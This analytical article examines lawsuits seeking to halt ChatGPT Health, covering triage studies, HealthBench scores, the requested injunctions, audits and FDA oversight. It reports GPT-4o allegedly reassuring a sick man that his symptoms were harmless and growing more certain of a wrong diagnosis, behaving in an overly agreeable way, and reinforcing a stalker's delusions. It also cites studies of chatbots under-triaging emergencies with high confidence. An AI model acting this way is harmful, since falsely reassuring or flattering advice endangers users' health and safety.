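In the complaint, Tech Justice Law and its partners correctly report the numbers of cases, conditions and responses. They also say ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in more than half of "acute cases", which is fair if "acute" means the four emergency cases. They don't mention that those cases involved only two illnesses or that ChatGPT Health missed no textbook emergencies.

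They make a more serious mistake about the crisis alerts, writing that "the more acute the medical crisis, the less reliable the system was" in advising people to go to the emergency room. The researchers found that pattern in the suicide banner, not in emergency-room advice. A judge who relied on the complaint could wrongly think that ChatGPT Health gave worse triage advice as patients got sicker, when it made the largest share of its mistakes on patients who could stay home.

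The lawyers also say a newer model scored below 70% on "realistic" conversations in August 2025. They cite the Ramaswamy study, but the figure isn't in that study. It matches SFGATE's account of OpenAI's test results.

The lawyers describe ChatGPT Health as built on GPT-4o's "foundational architecture", apparently to connect the study to Winters's injury. OpenAI may have reused methods and parts of GPT-4o in later models, but the lawyers don't say what ChatGPT Health inherited. Without those details, the study is evidence about one version of ChatGPT Health, not about the model that advised Winters.

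The lawyers state as fact that such products need safety testing before release, as medical devices do. The researchers wrote only that consumer health AI "may warrant" such a requirement. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where many of them work, also says only that the product "may fail" to send people to emergency care in many serious cases.

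### OpenAI's reply and the test of its argument

OpenAI welcomed the research but said the study didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT Health, according to Medical Economics. The company said it designed the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for triage decisions based on one message. The researchers acknowledged this but pointed out that they had given ChatGPT Health clear and complete descriptions, Digital Health Insights reports. They argue in the paper that the product would be unlikely to do better with the incomplete accounts real patients give.

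Both arguments are plausible. Patients leave things out, but a good question can bring out what they missed. The study's prompt prevented such questions because it required ChatGPT Health to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters. ChatGPT Health wasn't available to them in Australia, so they gave the same 60 cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the basic version of each case, without a friend's opinion or a barrier to care, and ran it twice per model. That gave 48 answers to the emergency cases in each main format.

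With the original prompt, the models under-triaged 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's wording but asked for a single letter, it fell to 21%. The answer format alone can therefore change the result considerably, although the models under-triaged more often in the natural version than with the original prompt.

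The free-text answers explain some of this. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the numbers were high or he couldn't check. Two AI judges had to reduce that advice to one level of urgency, and often chose "within 24–48 hours". The full advice could be good for someone who follows all of it, but a tired or frightened patient might remember only the less urgent part.

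The format had the opposite effect on an asthma case the team wrote. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a lettered option, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. So there is no simple rule for correcting the original study's 52%.

A physician on the team also disagreed that the original asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes, so the 52% figure depends heavily on that judgment. Three physicians had agreed on the original rating, so one objection doesn't overturn it, but it does make the original researchers' statement that "no experienced clinician would delay" care in these cases look too strong.

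One comparison in the critique makes ChatGPT Health look better than the full data do. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergency cases (25%) in their basic versions. But one of the three it got right was the asthma attack without test findings, which it missed in all 15 other versions, so that correct answer looks more like luck than its usual performance.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested only the first answer in each conversation, so OpenAI's main claim, that follow-up questions make the product safer, remains largely untested. Winters's chats are a reason not to assume this. He sent GPT-4o messages for weeks and, by his account, it stated the wrong diagnosis with increasing certainty.

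### Newer models and other emergencies

A later study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, concerns breathing problems, so it is closer to Winters's illness. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 7 of 150 answers (4.7%). Among high-risk cases, it did so in 4 of 50 (8%), compared with 16% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for xAI's Grok 4.1.

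This is much better than 52%, but the cases were different, so the gap doesn't measure how much ChatGPT improved. Because there were 50 high-risk answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 19%. The result is still more relevant than the January study to the July launch, when free users got GPT-5.5 Instant. It covers ChatGPT in general, not its use of connected health records.

A model's confidence may not help users spot the remaining mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) had chatbots rate the urgency of each case and their own confidence. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 that understated the urgency of an emergency.

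### What HealthBench measures

OpenAI's main public evidence comes from HealthBench, a test it built with 262 physicians. It contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria for judging the answers. GPT-4.1 does the scoring, and it agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, according to The Decoder.

Each HealthBench criterion carries points, and an answer can lose points for harmful or unhelpful behavior. Suppose an answer can earn 10 points for sending the patient to the emergency department, 6 for explaining the likely cause, 5 for asking about another symptom and 4 for using plain language. An answer that does everything except send the patient to the emergency department gets 15 of 25 points, or 60%. A HealthBench score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of answers are safe, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model misses fewer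 emergencies.

HealthBench Professional is a newer test of the tasks that doctors and other clinicians give to AI. OpenAI adjusts the scores on both tests for length, because a long answer has more chances to satisfy the criteria. These are the adjusted scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its August update and its later report on GPT-6 Astra:

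| Model | Role | HealthBench | HealthBench Professional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Free users at launch | 51.4 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July version | Paying users at launch | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | Free users from August | 53.3 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | Paying users from August | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Later, more capable model | 58.3 | 64.7 |

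The newer models improved most on HealthBench Professional, the test for clinicians. On the original HealthBench, which is closer to how Winters used ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below the 57.7 that OpenAI now reports for GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI says differences between top models on the original test are close to being mostly noise, and that HealthBench Professional better predicts gains on its internal health tests. That may be true, but OpenAI doesn't publish a separate emergency score in these reports, so outsiders can't check whether the models got better at handling emergencies.

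On the day of the launch, people without a subscription got a model that did much worse than the paid one on Professional, OpenAI's preferred health test. The free model, GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 38.4, below the 43.7 that The Decoder reported for answers written by physicians. The paid model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored far above both.

GPT-5.5 Instant looks better in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Physicians wrote answers to typical health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and other physicians reviewed 3,500 answers from people and models. The reviewers rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' on every measure and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to refer someone to care. It also beat GPT-4o in all five categories, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written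 answers, OpenAI says*.

This is some of the best evidence for OpenAI, because Winters accuses ChatGPT of missing warning signs. But the physicians were replying to a chat, not examining a patient, and OpenAI ran the comparison itself. The company also reports that the share of health answers with a flagged factual error fell by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, that could mean a drop from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%, for example.

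### What happens when people use the advice

A good answer helps only if the user describes the problem well and acts on the reply. Bean and colleagues (Nature Medicine, 2026) tested this in a randomized trial of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read medical scenarios and decided what was wrong and what care they needed. Some used GPT-4o or one of two other models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

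When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Users left out important details and didn't always follow a model's correct suggestions.

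This test may be the most useful one here in Winters's case, because it included GPT-4o, the model he used. It undercuts any claim that GPT-4o was a reliable guide to when people need care. OpenAI can point out that people using chatbots did no worse than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and that Winters had been searching the internet before he found ChatGPT. However, the participants weren't sick, and their short conversations couldn't reproduce weeks of reassurance.

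People may also trust bad advice too easily. In a 2025 NEJM AI study, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that participants rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers and often said they would follow the inaccurate advice, including by seeking care they didn't need. Misplaced trust can therefore lead to unnecessary visits as well as dangerous delays.

The evidence of benefit is stronger when a professional checks the advice. OpenAI worked with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, on a tool that used GPT-4o to warn clinicians about possible mistakes. In results published in 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an interview with OpenAI's Karan Singhal, describes the trial as showing a significant improvement in patients' outcomes. If that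 refers to the 2025 results, it overstates them, because the difference in how many patients later said they felt no better could have been due to chance.

The same model that allegedly misled Winters could therefore help a clinician who had examined the patient and could reject a bad suggestion. Winters had no clinician checking the model's suggestions during most of his chats. But many people ask a chatbot because they can't easily see a clinician. Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the Ramaswamy study, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited. For these people, the fair comparison may be between a chatbot and an internet search or no advice.

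### A tender groin as a test case

Ramaswamy and colleagues give suspected deep vein thrombosis as an example of an edge case, meaning the physicians thought two levels of urgency could be reasonable. This bears on Winters's last question to ChatGPT before his embolism, because that kind of clot may have caused his groin pain. OpenAI could use this to argue that even a good answer might not have sent him to the emergency department that night.

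It wouldn't justify dismissing the pain as harmless, as he says GPT-4o did. ChatGPT Health almost never went below the physicians' minimum in the edge cases, so the January product might have handled a suspected clot more safely. But a case written to suggest a clot is easier to assess than a vague message about twinges and tenderness, especially when the model has already attributed months of symptoms to something else.

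Researchers could test whether the current product would do better by writing a patient's messages and his answers to likely questions in advance, then running the whole conversation with and without connected records. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this kind of scripted test the most important missing experiment in their field. The test should also include patients with harmless groin pain, because a chatbot that sent everyone to the hospital would pass a test of only emergencies.

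## The request to halt ChatGPT Health

Winters wants a court to make OpenAI pass independent safety audits before it offers ChatGPT Health to the public. This is one of eight injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) that his lawyers request at the end of Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*. Nelson's parents asked for a similar set in May, according to PPC Land and eWeek.

| Subject | Winters | Nelson's parents |
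| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Consumer health products, including ChatGPT Health, until independent auditors find them safe | ChatGPT Health, until independent third parties certify it as safe |
| Ending conversations | When the user needs immediate medical help | During a medical crisis |
| Fixed refusals | Questions about diagnosis and treatment | Questions about illicit drugs |
| GPT-4o | Destroy it, or stop offering it to anyone | Remove it from consumer use |
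| Warnings | Psychological dependence and dangerous medical advice | Fuller safety warnings |
| Data | Delete training data and "derivatives" that come from people's use of GPT-4o, disclose the sources of training data, and keep records that auditors can check | None reported |

Winters's lawyers also give a shorter list of measures in the body of the complaint, under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). It omits the pause and the refusals, and it would have ChatGPT end conversations over self-harm, which wasn't Winters's problem. The lawyers wrote "among other measures", so they haven't given up the rest. In the final list, they call the product "ChatGPT-4o Health", a name OpenAI doesn't use. Slips like these are easy to correct, but they matter more in a request for an injunction because OpenAI would have to obey the exact wording.

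### Why the launch went ahead

Filing a complaint doesn't by itself halt ChatGPT Health. If the plaintiff wins, the court normally decides at the end of the case whether to grant the orders requested in the complaint. Under the UCL, a judge makes that decision without a jury.

A plaintiff who can't wait for the trial has to file a separate motion for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until then. In an emergency, the plaintiff can first ask for a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. California judges weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win, and whether the plaintiff would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. A strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker one on the other. The plaintiff usually has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. For a product as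 large as ChatGPT Health, that bond could be far more than Winters can afford.

Another OpenAI case in the same court shows how quickly a judge can act on such a request. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions while he stalked and harassed her. Her lawyers at Edelson PC filed the *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026) on April 10. Three days later, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

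But Doe was asking for much less. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required almost nothing more of the company, and she could name the person who was putting her in danger. A pause on ChatGPT Health would take the product away from everyone who uses it. Winters would also have trouble showing that he needs protection while the case is pending. He was hurt by ordinary ChatGPT and doesn't claim to use the new feature, so he would mostly be arguing on behalf of other people.

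Neither Winters nor Nelson's parents are known to have filed a motion for an early halt. They may have had good reasons, since their medical evidence probably isn't ready, and if they lost, OpenAI could cite a judge's view that the suit was likely to fail. But waiting has made a halt harder to win. On July 22 an order would have kept ChatGPT Health limited to its early testers. An order now would remove a feature that people have connected to their medical records, and judges are more reluctant to change an existing situation than to preserve it. OpenAI could also ask why, if the danger is as "imminent" as Winters's lawyers say, nobody has asked for emergency help in the nearly seven months since Nelson's parents sued.

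By early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on either request. ArentFox Schiff says Winters's case is in the group of ChatGPT suits in San Francisco. Bernard and Hendrix report that many of the dozen earlier suits by Tech Justice Law and its partners are also in that group, but they don't say whether Nelson's is. Tech Justice Law filed four more suits on October 14 and expects them to join the group. The judge will probably consider questions the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, well before deciding what should happen to ChatGPT Health, which most of these plaintiffs never used.

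### Lost money and a $20 subscription

Winters asks for the orders under the UCL. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if the practice they are challenging caused them to lose money or property. Physical injury alone, however severe, isn't enough.

The loss can be very small. In Kwikset v. Superior Court (2011), California's Supreme Court let buyers sue over locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." because they said they wouldn't have bought them without the label. In June 2025, Winters subscribed to ChatGPT Plus, which then cost $20 a month. That expense could be enough if he paid because he believed the medical advice was reliable.

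His lawyers don't make that argument. They mention the subscription only in a footnote and don't explain why he bought it. He had already used GPT-4o for a year, so he may have wanted a higher message limit. But June was also the month of his dizzy spells, when he was relying heavily on ChatGPT, and he may well have paid to keep asking about them. If that's true, the lawyers should add it to the complaint.

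They argue instead that Winters gave OpenAI "valuable personal data" in exchange for using ChatGPT. This argument is riskier, because judges have disagreed about whether people lose property under the UCL when a company collects their data. His medical bills and lost income might also count, but OpenAI would probably argue that those belong in his injury claims. Nelson's parents also need to show a financial loss, such as a subscription their son paid for.

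If Winters wins under the UCL, he can get restitution of the money OpenAI took from him, but not damages. Restitution for June and July 2025 might be $40, so the injunction is the main reason to bring this claim.

### Is the old practice still going on?

A judge can issue an injunction under the UCL only if the practice is continuing or likely to happen again. In Madrid v. Perot Systems (2005), a California appeals court rejected a request for an injunction over alleged manipulation of the state's electricity market because the plaintiff hadn't shown a threat of future harm.

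OpenAI can say the same about GPT-4o, which it retired from ChatGPT five months before Winters sued. The plaintiffs will want to define the practice more broadly, as giving people personal medical advice without a license or adequate safeguards. On that definition, the practice never stopped, and GPT-4o was one of the models OpenAI used for it. Tech Justice Law takes this view in its press release on the Nelson suit, writing that "nothing has shifted in OpenAI's business practices".

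But the broader definition makes Winters's own evidence less useful. His chats show how GPT-4o answered a sick man in 2025. To get an order against ChatGPT Health, he needs evidence about the models it uses now. The triage study his lawyers cite tested a version that OpenAI has since replaced.

The lawyers try to link ChatGPT Health to GPT-4o by saying it is built on that model's "foundational architecture". OpenAI says it launched the product with GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block it* (2026) reports that hundreds of physicians wrote health scenarios and scoring rules that OpenAI used to evaluate its models.

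Both accounts could be true, but that wouldn't prove much. In AI, "architecture" usually means how the parts of a neural network fit together, and most chatbots use some version of the same basic design. Two models with the same architecture can behave very differently after different training. It would be much better evidence of a continuing problem if OpenAI had reused the reward signals that made GPT-4o overly agreeable, but only OpenAI's internal records can show whether it did.

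The plaintiffs may have a stronger argument about the product around the model. Winters blames ChatGPT's memory for part of what happened to him, and ChatGPT Health launched with memory too. The plaintiffs could ask OpenAI for tests of how the current models answer health questions with memory on and off.

ArentFox Schiff points out that OpenAI announced its big improvements in health answers only after Winters was hurt. That timing may help him get damages, but it makes an injunction harder to get, because the judge has to consider whether similar harm is likely in the future, and better models make it less likely.

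### What a pause would leave running

If the judge ordered OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT Health, people could no longer connect their hospital records or Apple Health data, but they could still describe their symptoms to ordinary ChatGPT, type in blood pressure readings and upload lab results. Winters did this in 2025, so the pause he wants wouldn't have protected him.

The request to pause "healthcare-related products" could mean a wider order that covers every health answer ChatGPT gives. Bloomberg Law uses the same phrase for the Nelson suit. An order that wide would affect more than 300 million people a week. A judge would also have to define a health question, which could include a request for a dinner recipe without peanuts because it concerns an allergy.

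The pause is therefore either too narrow to prevent injuries like Winters's or so broad that it would be hard to justify on the evidence so far. The best argument for the narrow version is that connected records can make ChatGPT's mistakes more convincing. People may trust an answer more when it includes their own lab results, even if the model has misread them.

### What would an audit measure?

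Tech Justice Law's director, Meetali Jain, wants OpenAI to prove through "rigorous scientific testing and independent oversight" that ChatGPT Health is safe. The case for an audit is strong because OpenAI designs most of its health tests, runs them and chooses which results to publish. It also doesn't regularly report how often its models miss emergencies.

The complaint doesn't include a standard for the auditors to apply. It also leaves open who would choose them, who would pay, and how long their approval would last. A judge can't just order OpenAI to be safe, because an injunction has to be clear enough that the company knows how to obey it.

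At a minimum, an audit would have to measure how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies and how often it sends people to the hospital unnecessarily. Based on the lawsuits, it should also cover long conversations, drug combinations and wrong or outdated records. Each of these needs its own passing mark, and stricter marks require more test cases. To be 95% confident that ChatGPT Health misses fewer than 5% of emergencies, auditors would need to test it on about 60 varied emergency cases with no misses. For a limit of 1%, they would need about 300.

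Medical advice lines staffed by people could provide a benchmark, but they also make mistakes. In a 2011 review of telephone triage outside office hours, Huibers and colleagues found that about 89% of real patients with urgent problems got safe advice. In studies where simulated patients called with high-risk symptoms, only 46% of calls were handled safely. A chatbot that did as well as those phone lines would still miss many emergencies. Doctors and engineers can supply the error rates, but the judge would have to make the policy decision of whether such rates are acceptable for a free product available at any hour, or whether OpenAI should meet a stricter standard because it serves so many people.

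OpenAI also changes its models faster than most auditors work. It changed the paid model twice in the first three months. Requiring a full new audit for each update would keep ChatGPT Health paused much of the time and might delay a safer model. But if updates needed no audit, the approval would soon apply to a model that nobody was using. A sensible compromise would be for auditors to run a fixed set of private test cases on every update and do a full review once or twice a year.

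I think something like this is more likely to come from a settlement than from a judge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long required companies that settle privacy cases to hire outside assessors. Those companies usually choose and pay their own assessors, though, which the plaintiffs would want to avoid.

### The price of fixed refusals

Winters's lawyers also want ChatGPT to refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, with no way around the refusal. This would apply to ordinary ChatGPT, so it might have protected him. With that restriction, ChatGPT couldn't have told him that he had dysautonomia or written his recovery plan.

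It could also have blocked the answer he needed most on the night before his embolism, which was that groin pain after weeks in a recliner could mean a blood clot and that he should go to the hospital. A strict filter might have stopped that answer because naming a possible clot is a step toward a diagnosis. The same rule could have stopped ChatGPT from warning the family in Indonesia about a stroke. A refusal that always added "see a doctor today" would be safer, but people would soon learn to ignore that advice if they got it for every cold.

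People with little access to doctors would lose the most, since someone without insurance may be choosing between a chatbot and nothing, especially at night. But it's unclear how much they would lose. In the UK trial described earlier, chatbots didn't help people choose the right level of care. If that is still true, refusals would harm users less than OpenAI suggests. Refusals could lead to deaths, though, if newer models give much better advice that people understand and follow. OpenAI has good evidence that its models' answers have improved, but not that ordinary users make better decisions with them.

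A narrower order would be easier to defend. The judge could bar ChatGPT from telling people that a new or worsening symptom is harmless, or from discouraging them from getting care, while still letting it explain possible causes. More people would see a doctor for minor problems, but the order would directly address what Winters says happened to him.

The requested refusals also conflict with the audit. The pause would end once auditors approved ChatGPT Health, but the refusals have no end date, so OpenAI could pass every test of how well its models assess symptoms and still have to stop them from doing so. The lawyers ask for both the audit and the refusals, though they may intend the refusals as a fallback.

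Ordering ChatGPT to refuse questions would also raise a free-speech problem if chatbot answers count as speech. Courts are especially wary of restricting speech before a trial shows it is unlawful, which is another reason to expect any such order to come at the end of the case.

### Destroying GPT-4o

OpenAI no longer offers GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but retiring a model doesn't delete it. Winters wants the company to destroy it, or at least to stop offering it to anyone.

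Destroying GPT-4o soon would be a mistake because it is evidence. Experts could use it to test whether memory, flattery or poor medical judgment produced the answers Winters got, and plaintiffs in the other cases will want similar tests. OpenAI might want them too, if it thinks they would help its defense.

The request to delete "derivatives" could have a much larger effect. OpenAI trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out, so newer models may have learned from conversations with GPT-4o. Read broadly, the order could require OpenAI to delete the models behind ChatGPT Health. US regulators have forced companies to delete models before. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. But the FTC had accused Everalbum of misusing the photos. Winters mainly complains about bad advice, and deleting training data wouldn't do much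 to fix that.

### What state officials could do

Some of the problems with Winters's request arise because he is a private plaintiff. California's attorney general can sue under the UCL without having lost money, and would find it easier to get an early order. Under IT Corp. v. County of Imperial (1983), once a public agency shows it will probably win, the judge generally presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company. In 2020 the state and several cities used the UCL against Uber and Lyft and won a preliminary injunction about three months after suing, although it was on hold during the appeal.

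Other states are already suing OpenAI. In a June complaint, the Florida Attorney General asks for equitable relief, which can include an injunction, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Bernard and Hendrix note that, with the eight suits from October, courts in nine states could consider similar claims at the same time. If the courts order different safeguards, OpenAI may find it simplest to apply the strictest ones nationwide.

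### How the FDA treats health software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the agency best equipped to run the kind of review Winters wants. It already decides what evidence a company needs before it can sell a medical device. Because AI devices keep changing, the FDA also lets their makers get planned updates approved in advance.

The FDA updated two guidance documents on January 6, 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. Guidance explains how the agency intends to apply the law but isn't binding. The first document covers wellness products, which the FDA mostly leaves alone if they are low-risk and make no claims about diagnosing or treating disease. The new version gives makers of wearables more freedom, for example to estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes. Tracking sleep in ChatGPT Health would easily count as a wellness use, but telling someone whether chest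 pain can wait would not.

The second document covers software that helps with medical decisions. Federal law exempts some of this software from device rules, but only if it advises health care professionals who can check the reasons for its recommendations. The FDA relaxed its approach to these tools in 2026, but the exemption still doesn't cover software that advises patients, who usually can't check the reasoning. It therefore doesn't cover ChatGPT Health's answers to consumers.

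That doesn't automatically make ChatGPT Health a medical device. A product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health isn't for either. This disclaimer may help OpenAI more with the FDA than in Winters's case. But it isn't conclusive, because the FDA can also consider a company's advertising and other evidence of what it intends. OpenAI's claim that its models are better at recognizing when people need urgent care could count against the company.

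The FDA often chooses not to enforce its rules, even for software that may be a medical device. Under an older policy, it takes this approach to apps that use a symptom checklist to suggest possible conditions and advise people when to see a doctor. ChatGPT Health does something similar, but it also draws on medical records and can discuss almost any illness or drug. Marty Makary, who led the FDA when it issued the January guidance, indicated at the time that the agency wouldn't try to police software that simply provides information, giving ChatGPT as an example.

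The FDA has looked more closely at mental health. Its digital health advisers are considering whether mental health tools that use generative AI need review before release, according to ArentFox Schiff. A rule limited to those tools might help people like Lines but wouldn't cover a case involving a missed blood clot.

Winters can't make the FDA act, and private plaintiffs can't enforce the federal device law. OpenAI could also argue that regulators, not a trial judge, should decide how to test health software. California judges sometimes decline to hear UCL claims for this reason, as an appeals court did in Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital (2007), a case about nursing home staffing. The argument would be much stronger if the FDA were reviewing ChatGPT Health.
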